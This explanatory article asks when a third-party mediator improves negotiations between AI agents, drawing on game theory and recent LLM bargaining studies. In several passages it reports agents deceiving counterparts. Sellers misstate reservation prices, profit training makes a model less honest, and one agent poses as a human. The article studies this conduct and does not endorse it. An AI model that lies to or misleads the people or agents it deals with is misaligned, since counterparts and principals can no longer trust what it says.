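# Should a Third-Party Mediator Be Placed Between Two AI Agents? When Mediation Helps and When It Hurts

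## What a mediator does, and why two AI agents might need one

An AI agent is an AI system, now usually a large language model, that pursues a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents increasingly deal with other agents as well as with people, negotiating prices, setting delivery dates and deciding who does what. Whoever sets up an encounter between two agents can let them deal with each other directly or add a mediator. A mediator is a third party that carries messages, suggests actions, drafts terms or acts for the parties, and it binds only those who agree to it.

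Direct negotiation takes fewer resources than mediation, and it can work well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran among its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend in a Slack channel, where the agents posted listings, made offers and closed sales in ordinary language without human approval. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. Participants rated the deals close to the midpoint of a seven-point scale on which either end meant "unfair to one side", and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

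This market had no mediator, and people with weaker agents got worse deals. Anthropic ran three more copies of the market in parallel, and in two of the four runs each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, as an agent instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did.

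A mediator might not close that gap. A third party that only passed offers along would pass along Haiku's weaker offers too. The case for a mediator has to rest on other problems, such as deals that should have happened but did not, or promises that nobody could enforce. A friendly market among colleagues is a poor place to look for either, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive.

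### How much power a mediator has

Mediators differ most in what they may do. In rising order of power, a mediator can:

1. relay messages between the parties, perhaps translating or filtering them, while adding no ideas of its own;
2. recommend an action to each party, often in private, which the party is free to ignore;
3. propose terms, such as a price or an exchange, that take effect only if both parties accept;
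4. act in the place of any party that delegates its move.

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, reserves the word "mediator" for the most powerful version. Each player chooses whether to delegate to the mediator or act alone. The mediator sees how many players have delegated and plays the same action for all of them. Even this mediator cannot bind a player who acts alone, unlike an arbitrator, whose decision binds the parties even if they disagree with it.

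Managers and monitors are easy to confuse with mediators. A manager assigns work to agents that already answer to it, so the agents have nothing to agree on. A monitor watches the exchange and reports on it without intervening. One system can both monitor and mediate within a single conversation. *ProMediate* (2025) tests a mediator for group negotiations that scores the conversation for breakdowns in perception, emotion, thinking and communication. The mediator only monitors until the score passes a threshold, and then it speaks.

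An AI system that bargains for one side is an agent, even if it sounds neutral. Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch's framework, explained in MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (September 2026), seats an agent in front of its principal and a mediator between the parties.

### Where direct negotiation breaks down

A mediator is worth adding only if two agents fail in a way that a third party can fix when they deal with each other directly. Three main kinds of failure might qualify.

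One reason two agents might need a mediator is private information, which one party has and the other does not. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go as high as $1,000. That $1,000 is the buyer's reservation price, the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. If the seller would accept $800, any price between $800 and $1,000 leaves both better off, and the total gains, the sum of what the two parties gain compared with no deal, are $200. But a buyer's agent that admits to $1,000 will probably pay close to that, so it insists on $600. The seller's agent likewise holds out for $1,100, and they fail to agree. A mediator that heard both limits in confidence could tell the agents that a deal is possible, or name a price, without revealing the limits. Showing each agent the other's figures does not reliably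 help, since full disclosure in the paper's experiments raised total gains for some models and lowered them for others.

Another is a lack of commitment, where a commitment is a promise that its maker cannot later break. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a scenario in which two AI companies must each decide whether to delay a release and finish their safety work. Both companies would rather both delay than both rush, yet each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. If the companies' agents promise each other to delay, their promises are cheap talk, meaning that either agent can make one freely and is not bound by it. Across 490 scenarios with this structure, the 15 models tested reached mutual restraint 47% of the time on average. A mediator can help with the incentive itself only if it can hold the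 parties to an agreement, which a mediator that only relays messages or gives advice cannot do.

The last is drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned role or goal during a long exchange. Two agents in Project Deal had a surprisingly long discussion about a free day out with an employee's dog, during which one explained that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The outing went ahead without harm. An agent can also slip into its counterpart's role, which researchers call echoing, and then nobody represents its principal. A third party that reads the exchange could catch this, but a reminder in the agent's own instructions might also work.

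### A coin toss that helps both sides

The simplest useful mediator needs no secrets and no power to enforce anything. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example in which two parties must pick a message format, either free-form language or a structured protocol. The first has a powerful model and prefers language. The second pays dearly for every word its model processes and prefers structure. If the formats clash, both lose. The payoffs, with the first party's listed first, are:

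| | Second party: language | Second party: structured |
|---|---|---|
| First party: language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| First party: structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

In the original, the principals choose the format before their agents meet. The arithmetic is the same if the agents choose it themselves.

The standard prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. If both parties choose language, they are in equilibrium, because a party that switched would fall to −2. They are also in equilibrium if both choose structure. But neither party knows which equilibrium to expect, and each has a favourite.

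In a third equilibrium, the parties choose at random and independently. The first party picks language with probability 7/12 and the second with probability 5/12. These odds leave each side indifferent between its options. For the first party, language is worth 5 × 5/12 − 2 × 7/12 = 11/12, and structure is worth 3 × 7/12 − 2 × 5/12, which is also 11/12. The second party's average is the same. This is a poor result for a game in which matching formats earn the parties 8 points in total, and it happens because the formats clash slightly more than half the time.

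Now suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin and recommends "language" to both parties on heads and "structured" to both on tails. If both obey, each averages 4. Neither gains by disobeying alone. When the recommendation is "language", the first party knows that the second has heard the same, so it gets 5 by obeying and −2 by disobeying. When the recommendation is "structured", it gets 3 by obeying and −2 by disobeying. The second party faces the same choice with the 5 and 3 swapped.

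*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea of a correlated equilibrium. A mediator picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each party only its own action. The scheme is an equilibrium if no party can expect to do better by departing from any recommendation it might receive, given what that recommendation implies about the others' actions and assuming the others follow their own recommendations.

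Compared with independent mixing, the coin toss is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one party is better off and neither is worse off. Compared with a fixed rule that everyone uses language, the coin toss is fairer but not a Pareto improvement, because the total stays at 8 and the first party drops from 5 to 4. Madmon and Tennenholtz also show that a mediator with money could settle the matter by promising a bonus of 8 to whichever party chooses language when the other does not. Language is then each party's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay.

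The two parties could toss the coin themselves. Each sends a 0 or a 1 at the same time, and they choose language if the digits match and structure if they differ. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot bias the result. If they send their digits in turn, whoever goes second can choose the result. So this example does not justify a third party if the agents can send messages simultaneously.

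### What private advice adds, and where it stops

A mediator is harder to replace when its advice has to stay private. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If they crash, both get 0. In the best Nash equilibrium, each swerves with probability 2/3, and their expected total is 9.33. A mediator can do better by advising each driver privately. Half the time it tells both to swerve, and otherwise it tells one, picked at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. This raises the expected total to 10.5, the most that any correlated equilibrium of this game can reach.

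The scheme works because a driver told to swerve does not know what the other has been told. The odds are two to one that the other will also swerve, so obeying and going straight have the same expected payoff, 14/3. If the drivers could hear each other's instructions, the scheme would fail, because a driver who knew that the other would swerve would go straight and get 7. As Vida and Forges (2011) point out in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, both parties to a plain conversation know every message in it, so they cannot imitate private recommendations. In a two-party game without private information, talk alone can achieve at most an average of the Nash equilibria.

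However, advice fails when a party can gain by ignoring it. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024) discusses a game in which the only equilibrium pays each party 3. A mediator that chose among three particular outcomes with equal odds would give each an average of 4, but a party that hears its recommendation can sometimes do better by ignoring it. If each party must instead decide before the draw whether to let the mediator act for it, with the same odds and payoffs, both sign up, because a party that stays out while the other signs up can expect at most 8/3.

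How much real agents need such help varies by model. In the format-style games of *GT-HarmBench*, where two copies of a model want to match but prefer different options, the copies matched only 47% of the time without communication. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had identical copies of each of 13 models choose once, without messages, and scored them on a scale where 0 is the worst-paying symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. In this kind of game, the frontier model GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly halfway between 0 and 1, while the small open model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. Copies that reason alike tend to both hold out or both give way, which leaves nothing to break the tie when success requires only one to give way. A coin flip would break it, and pairing different models helps somewhat, raising the matching rate by about six points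 in the tests of Cobben and colleagues.

### What to ask of a mediator

Agents seem willing to take advice. Forges and Ray report that in laboratory experiments the vast majority of human subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, and Cobben and colleagues found something similar in language models when they compared five remedies for bad joint outcomes. A "trusted mediator" did best, raising the share of socially best choices by 0.31 from a baseline of 0.62. But their mediator was a line in the prompt stating that a respected third party had recommended a certain action, and the researchers had filled in the action that was best for the pair. The result is good evidence that models follow advice, but little evidence about whether a mediator could work out good advice on its own.

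Vida and Forges compare a mediator that collects every party's secrets before advising with one that learns nothing and only coordinates how the parties talk. They prove that, for two parties, the mediator that learns nothing can achieve essentially everything the one that collects secrets can, provided the conversation is long enough. A designer who assumes that a mediator must see everything may therefore be giving up privacy unnecessarily.

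Whether a mediator helps also depends on what it can do and what it is compared with. Advice and delegation gave opposite results in the game above, and a mediator that does better than two agents who cannot communicate with each other may still do worse than a published standard or a better prompt.

A test of mediation should report how the gains are divided as well as their sum, because total gains can rise while one side ends up worse off, as the first party does when a coin toss replaces a rule that favoured it. The test should also measure effects on outsiders. Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that mediation can hurt them, for example the makers of tools that a mediator steers the parties away from. If two sellers' agents used a mediator to keep their prices up, a test that measured only the sellers' results would count it as a success even though their customers paid higher prices.

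## Two trading agents and a mediator that proposes the deal

Erdogan and colleagues compared two ways for two agents to trade goods. In one, the agents bargained directly. In the other, a third agent acted as mediator and proposed a single trade, which the two could only accept or reject. The mediator came close to the best possible result when it knew exactly what the goods were worth to each side. When it knew less, the agents did better by bargaining directly.

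### How the market works

Two agents, A and B, hold different amounts of two resources, X and Y. Both can see who holds what, but each has its own value for a unit of each resource. They barter without money, so an agent's gain is the value to it of what it receives minus the value to it of what it gives up. This market follows the paper's rules:

| | Holds | Value of each X | Value of each Y |
|---|---|---|---|
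| A | 3 X, 1 Y | 10 | 90 |
| B | 1 X, 3 Y | 60 | 40 |

Each X is worth 50 more to B than to A, and each Y is worth 50 more to A than to B. The total gains therefore grow by 50 with every X that goes to B and every Y that goes to A. The best trade swaps all three of A's X for all three of B's Y. But B would rather give fewer Y for the same three X:

| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total gains | Share of maximum |
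|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X | 3 Y | 240 | 60 | 300 | 100% |
| 3 X | 2 Y | 150 | 100 | 250 | 83% |
| 3 X | 1 Y | 60 | 140 | 200 | 67% |

The last column is the paper's main measure, and a negotiation that ends without a trade scores zero. The paper also reports a score for the best offer either agent made, counting only offers that would have left neither agent worse off. Suppose A offers three for three, B counters with one Y for three X, and A accepts. The best offer scores 100% and the outcome scores 67%, because A proposed the best trade but the agents agreed to a worse one.

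The researchers varied what each agent knew about the other's values:

- **Least:** an agent knows only its own values.
- **Coarse:** it also knows which resource the other values more.
- **Full:** it also knows the other's exact values.

With coarse information, B knows only that A prefers Y to X. A gains from any equal swap of X for Y, so B can safely offer three Y for three X. But B cannot tell whether A would give three X for one Y. If A valued X at 40 and Y at 60, A would lose 60 on that trade and refuse it. With full information, B can calculate from A's actual values that A would still gain 60, and can demand the lopsided trade with some confidence that A will accept.

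A mediator told to maximise total gains has no reason to propose the lopsided trade. It needs the values only to check that 300 is more than 200 and that both agents gain from the full swap.

### The mediator against direct negotiation

The mediation test used 30 markets in which B had more to gain than A from a lopsided trade, as in the example. In direct negotiation, A spoke first and the agents exchanged up to eight messages, with at most three proposals each. In the mediated version, a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise total gains, proposed one trade. Each agent then accepted or rejected it in private, and the trade went ahead only if both accepted.

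With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum total gains. But in direct negotiation, all four models tested reached higher total gains with coarse information than with full information. Direct negotiation did better than mediation when the information was coarse or at its most limited. The agents could learn from each other's offers and replies, while the mediator had to make its one proposal using only the information it had at the start.

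However, the mediator should not have needed exact values. In all the paper's two-resource markets, each agent prefers the resource that the other holds in bulk, and the full swap is the best trade. A mediator that saw both agents' rankings could have proposed this swap, knowing that both would gain. If the mediator did not achieve this trade, either it proposed something else or an agent rejected a profitable trade. A fixed rule that each agent hands over all of the resource it holds in bulk would have found the best trade in all these markets without a mediator or exact values.

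A designer should also compare the best mediation with the best direct negotiation. In the main study of ten models and 90 two-resource markets, GPT-6 Sol reached 97.7% of the maximum by negotiating directly with coarse information, so even a perfect mediator could have added only 2.3 points. GPT-6 Luna reached 79.0% at best, so a mediator could have added up to 21 points, but only if it were better than Luna at finding trades.

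### Do exact values tempt negotiators?

The mediation test suggests that exact values tempt agents into demands that shrink the total. The main study supports this for some models but not for others. These are the average shares of the maximum that pairs of the same model reached by direct negotiation:

| Model | Coarse information | Full information | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% | −6.9 |
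| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% | +13.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% | +10.1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with full information, and Grok 4.3 did better.

To see why totals fell, Erdogan and colleagues counted extractive counteroffers, such as B's reply of one Y for three X. Compared with the offer it answers, an extractive counteroffer raises the proposer's gain but lowers the other side's gain and the total. In markets where B had more to gain from such offers, full information raised their number from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.63 to 1.13 for Opus 5.5. With GPT-6 Sol, B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total while A's fell by 22.5%.

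But extractive counteroffers do not always lower the total. GPT-6 Luna made more of them with full information in every group of markets, and its total gains still rose. With Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both A and B gained from full information in every group. This is probably because exact values also help agents find good trades. Without full information, Sonnet 5 and Luna were missing more than a quarter of the available gains, so they had much room to improve, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already near the maximum.

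Results from larger markets fit this explanation. With ten resources, the agents had to work out which ones to trade, and swapping everything they held in bulk achieved only 43–72% of the maximum. In these markets, full information raised total gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with full information when there were only two resources, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

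The harm from temptation is clearest in the paper's auctions, where finding the right trades was easy. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and a matched pair traded only if the buyer's price was at least the seller's. Full information cut total gains from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum for Opus 5.5 and from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7. The prices still matched buyers with sellers in a way that could have produced over 99% of the gains, but sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so profitable trades fell through. Nine of the ten models did worse overall with full information.

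When the agents bargained over the price of a single item, full information sometimes led to more deals but less equal splits. Scores ranged from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. With six messages, full information raised the average score for seven of the ten models. Grok 4.7 agents reached a deal every time with full information, up from 80% with coarse information, but their score fell from 0.71 to 0.17. The sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

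An agent that knows the other side's reservation price can still get the worse deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents running the same model bargained over cheap groceries and household goods. In all five models tested, when only one agent knew both reservation prices, the other got the better deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, informed sellers got 29% of the gains and uninformed buyers got 70%. The uninformed agents opened with aggressive offers, often beyond what the other side could accept, while the informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. When both agents knew both prices, they split the gains nearly evenly.

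The instructions may explain part of the difference. Erdogan and colleagues told their trading agents to calculate the other side's gain from each serious offer, and not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable. This is good advice for a negotiator, but it also describes how to make an extractive counteroffer. Training can have a similar effect. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, it became better at bargaining but less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the total gains fell.

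### What else could explain the mediator's success

In the mediation test, the mediator differed from the negotiators in its goal, prompt, procedure and information. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a comparison of whole designs, not as a measure of what happens when exact values move from the agents to a mediator.

Two agents told to maximise total gains might do just as well without a mediator. The researchers did not test this, but related work shows how much instructions can matter. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a fully booked clinic where urgent patients needed appointments. Either each patient had a separate agent or one coordinator served them all. With Claude Opus 5, the separate agents succeeded in 70.5% of cases and the coordinator in 84.3%. Three extra instructions, such as to book the appointment before ending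 the call, raised the separate agents' success rate to 95.3%.

However, instructions were not always enough. In another of their tests, agents working for different researchers shared a limited computing budget. Adding a lead agent told to create the most value improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only advise.

Changing the agents' instructions is also harder to arrange when the parties are bargaining. In the example market, B's principal gets 60 from the full swap and 140 from the lopsided trade, so it has little reason to tell its agent to aim for the highest total. It might refuse to use the mediator for the same reason, though the experiment didn't give the parties that option.

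A mediator could also reasonably aim for something other than the highest total. The full swap gives A 80% of the gains. A mediator that maximised the product of the two gains, which is how the paper scores its price negotiations, would instead propose two Y for three X, because 150 × 100 is more than 240 × 60. Adding up gains also assumes they are on a common scale. The researchers ensured this by making each agent's two values add up to 100, but two real principals may have no common scale unless they can put their values in money.

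The procedure may also account for some of the mediator's success. B could not answer the mediator's proposal with a counteroffer, so B had to choose between 60 and nothing. If B could reject a proposal and wait for another, it might hold out for more. But a mediator that could ask questions might need less information at the start. In direct negotiation, raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1's total gains by 30.6 points with the least information, but by only 2.8 points with full information.

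The researchers also gave the mediator an advantage by telling it the true values. In practice, an agent may not know what its own principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then traded books for them. An agent's ranking of the books matched its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people, not because they traded badly. In the worked market, a mediator that had A's two values reversed would find no trade that seemed to benefit both sides, and the 300 would be lost.

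Agents may also misreport values to get a better deal. However, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that language models reported their preferences truthfully more often than people did under comparable rules.

The choice of markets also favoured the mediator. The researchers tested mediation only in markets with two resources where B had more to gain from a lopsided trade. With ten resources, exact values helped direct negotiators too, so the advantage of giving those values only to a mediator might shrink or disappear.

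In more complex markets, though, a mediator may have more room to improve on direct negotiation. In the 160 negotiation tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), agents usually agreed but rarely got close to the highest possible total. Claude came close most often, in 21.2% of cases, and its deals were often lopsided. GPT-6 Sol's 97.7% may be due more to the simplicity of the two-resource markets than to how well agents negotiate.

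Finally, the two agents and the mediator were always copies of the same model. Erdogan and colleagues mixed models only in direct negotiation, where the effect of full information again depended on which models were paired. Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained between 10.8 and 23.8 points from full information, depending on the group of markets, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points wherever one side had more to gain from a lopsided trade. The study did not test a strong mediator between two weaker agents, where mediation might help most. Such a mediator could also protect the weaker side in an unequal pair like those in Project Deal, since its proposal would depend on what each side values rather than how well it haggles.

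## A buyer and a seller who hide their prices

The mediator in the trading test didn't have to ask each side what the item was worth to them. When a mediator does have to ask, the buyer may understate its value and the seller may overstate its own. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how much value this loses when one buyer and one seller bargain over a single item, and their result limits what any mediator can add.

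### Why each side shades its report

Suppose the buyer's reservation price is v, what the item is worth to it, and the seller's is c, what parting with the item costs it. Each price is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. If the two traded whenever v exceeded c, they would trade half the time, with an average combined gain of 1/3 per trade. The ideal average gain, counting the times they don't trade, is therefore 1/6.

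Now suppose a mediator asks both parties for their numbers and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price at the midpoint. If the seller is honest, an honest buyer with a value of 0.8 buys from every seller whose cost is below 0.8 and gains 0.16 on average, counting failed deals as zero. If the buyer reports r instead, its average gain is 0.8r − 0.75r², which peaks at 0.213 when r is 0.533. The lower report reduces the price in every trade that still happens. The buyer loses the trades with sellers whose costs lie between 0.533 and 0.8, but an honest buyer would have gained at most 0.133 from any of those.

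A buyer facing an honest seller does best by reporting two-thirds of what the item is worth to it, whatever that amount is. The seller has the matching incentive to exaggerate its cost. When both misreport, some trades that would have benefited both don't happen.

### What no mediator can achieve

A better-designed mediator might give both parties a reason to be honest. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) works out the limits of what any scheme can achieve. It starts from the revelation principle, which holds that a mediator can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any bargaining game with both parties reporting honestly. The mediator asks each party for its value in confidence, calculates what each would have done in the original game, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained in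 the original game by acting as though its value were different, so the original game would not have been in equilibrium.

We therefore need to study only schemes in which honesty is in each party's interest. Any limit on what those schemes can achieve also applies to haggling, sealed bids and long conversations between language models, as long as the parties play an equilibrium.

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rests on four premises:

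1. Values are private. Each party knows its own value but only the range and odds of the other's. The two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value within a range is possible.
2. Both parties are free to walk away. Once a party knows its own value, it must expect at least to break even by taking part.
3. There is no outside money. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
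4. Reports are strategic. Each party reports whatever serves it best.

Under these premises, no scheme can bring about every trade in which v exceeds c and no others.

Ideal trade doesn't create enough gain to keep both parties honest. A buyer with a value of 0.81 can report 0.80, and would then trade as often and pay the same as a buyer at 0.80, but gain 0.01 more from each trade. An honest report must leave it at least as well off. In ideal trade, a buyer with value t trades with probability t, so adding up these small steps from 0 to v gives a buyer with value v a minimum gain of v²/2. This averages 1/6 over all buyers, and sellers must also gain 1/6 on average for the same reason. Honest reporting therefore requires an average total gain of 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. An outsider would have to pay the missing 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy is enough.

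Without a subsidy, the mediator has to block the trades with the least to gain. Suppose it allows a trade only if v exceeds c by at least g. Keeping both parties honest then costs (1 − g)³/3 on average, and trade creates an average gain of (1 − g)²(1 + 2g)/6. As g rises from 0, the gain first covers the cost at g = 1/4, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other scheme without a subsidy yields a larger average gain. The parties trade in 9/32 of cases and gain 1/2 on average when they do, so the average gain across all cases is 9/64. This is about 84% of the ideal, even though the scheme blocks 44% of the worthwhile trades.

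### Sealed bids do just as well

Two parties can reach this limit without a mediator who knows their values. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a rule under which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. This is the simple mediator's rule from above, except that nobody expects the buyer and seller to be honest.

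In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller whose cost is c asks 2c/3 + 1/4. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the buyer bids 0.617, the seller asks 0.583, and they trade at the midpoint, 0.6. If c is 0.6 instead, the seller asks 0.65 and there is no deal, though any price between 0.6 and 0.8 would have benefited both. The bid is at least as high as the ask exactly when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, so the parties get the full expected gain of 9/64. In this example, no mediator can do better than the best direct protocol.

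But the parties may not find that equilibrium. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, a report on eight experiments with people, notes that the rule has many equilibria of widely differing efficiency. Three of them compare with ideal trade as follows:

| How the parties behave | Pairs that trade | Average total gains | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal trade | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Both shade by the formulas above | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
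| Both trade only at a price of 1/2 | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Buyers always bid 0, sellers always ask 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The last row is also an equilibrium, even though nothing is ever sold. But the people in the experiments captured a large part of the gains and bid roughly along straight lines, as in the 84% equilibrium.

A mediator could help agents reach the better equilibrium. It could recommend the two formulas, or it could take honest reports of v and c and do the shading itself, having the agents trade whenever v exceeds c by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 1/2)/3. But a designer could do without the mediator by writing the formulas into both agents' instructions. A fixed price of 1/2 is even simpler, since each agent only has to say yes or no, and it gives up only nine more percentage points.

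If the mediator does the shading, it has to keep to its rule. The revelation principle assumes a referee who can commit to the scheme even after learning everyone's values, according to lecture notes on the theorem from Ohio State University. When v is 0.8 and c is 0.6, the mediator must refuse the trade even though it knows that a price of 0.7 would benefit both sides. If the parties expect it to relent, or to improve the deal afterwards, they have a reason to shade again. A language model trained to be helpful might have trouble keeping to the rule.

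### Ways round the limit

To do better than 84%, a designer has to give up one of the premises.

A subsidy requires dropping the ban on outside money, and it is poor value here because the outsider pays 1/6, about 0.167, to raise total gains by 0.026.

If the mediator can check the seller's invoices and the buyer's budget, their values are no longer private. The mediator is then in the same position as the one that received true values in the trading test, and it can approve every worthwhile trade.

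Myerson and Satterthwaite cite an earlier scheme, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, that achieves ideal trade without a subsidy. However, a party that already knows its value may expect to lose by taking part, and so walk away. An arbitrator could prevent this by imposing the scheme, while a mediator would need both parties to sign up before they learned their values.

The theorem also fails if the ranges do not overlap. When every possible buyer values the item above every possible seller's cost, a fixed price between the two ranges always works. A fixed price can also work if only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others.

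Shared ownership is a less obvious solution. The Ohio State notes describe two partners who each own half of an item and value the whole item between 0 and 1. Each reports a value, and whoever reports more buys the other's half for a third of its own report. Neither knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, so the incentives to understate and overstate its value cancel out. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, neither partner expects to lose, and the item always goes to the one who values it more. Two agents dividing a jointly owned asset could use this rule directly.

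Honest agents would remove the last premise, and language models might supply them.

### Do language models shade their prices?

The theorem assumes that the parties are in equilibrium. That is a strong assumption even for people, and the economist Vincent Crawford has revisited the theorem without it. With language models, researchers can observe the parties' behavior instead of assuming it.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a version of the sealed-bid rule with up to six rounds. In each round, both agents submitted a price and a message at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint as soon as the bid reached the ask. In the condition closest to the theorem, each agent knew its own reservation price and only the range of the other's. A judge model that saw both reservation prices then scored each agent from 0 to 4 on how honest it had been about its own and on how much it had believed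 the other agent.

The agents hid their prices. On the honesty scale, 0 is an outright lie, 1 is a technically true but misleading claim, and 2 is withholding information without lying. The five models averaged 0.96 to 1.35 as sellers and 1.45 to 1.81 as buyers. One seller running Claude Opus 4.7 misstated its cost twice in one negotiation, once giving a minimum price about $1 above the true one.

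They were also fairly wary, with average credulity scores from 1.44 to 2.05, where 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically. When only the other agent knew both prices, the uninformed agents were more trusting, at 2.25 to 2.69. A second judge model recorded outright lies more often but ranked the experiments by honesty in almost the same order, so the comparisons between experiments are more reliable than the scores themselves.

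Despite all this, the agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of these negotiations. This does not contradict the theorem, because the buyer's and seller's price ranges in the study never overlap. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's cost lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's value between $2.10 and $3.00, so every pair could have traded at a fixed price of $2.10.

The prices agents offered mattered more than what they said. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, an uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage over an informed seller, while an uninformed seller kept nearly all of its own. After one kind of training for profit, a seller running Qwen3-8B pushed the average price above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

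### Delay, failure and losses

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared nine models with a theoretical benchmark in a supply-chain problem. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. A buyer who expects high demand would like the seller to believe it is low, because the seller would then ask for less.

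In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, the agents compared with the benchmark as follows:

| | Language models | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of maximum gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of maximum gains, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Delay looks like the main failure, but the size of the loss depends on how fast gains are assumed to shrink. Liang and Xu told the agents that each party's gains shrank by 10% to 60% per round, depending on the condition. As they point out, a round between language models takes seconds, so the true loss from delay could be close to zero unless people have to approve each offer. The agents missed 4.6% of the possible gains, not counting delay. Poorly chosen quantities and other weak terms caused most of that loss, and failed deals caused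 about a quarter.

The buyers hid their demand less than they might have. Liang and Xu classified each turn by the strategy in the agent's reasoning. On average, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in about 14% of turns, while low-demand buyers, who gain by being believed, signalled their low demand in about 65%. Theory predicts this pattern, but buyers posed least often when they were impatient, which is when they had the most reason to under the benchmark. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand opened at 78 units on average and those with low demand at 42, close to their true needs.

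A mediator that knew the buyer's demand could have proposed the right quantity in the first round, but two weaker remedies might recover much of the loss. The first is better instructions for sellers who speak first. They usually opened near 60 units, the average of the two cases, but better instructions could lead them to offer terms that a high-demand buyer would accept and a low-demand buyer would refuse. The second is an automatic profit check before signing. The agents sometimes agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, almost entirely because of two older models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, and the check would catch these contracts.

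In both studies, a deal that benefited both sides always existed, so neither tests the hardest part of the problem, finding out whether to trade at all. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 15,000 negotiations among five models. When the hidden prices left room for a deal, the models reached one 86% to 98% of the time. When there was no room, sellers facing OpenAI's o3 still accepted a loss 5% of the time. The high closing rates are partly due to the price ranges. For the study's Craigslist listings, a fixed price at the top of the seller's range would have closed about 89% of the possible deals.

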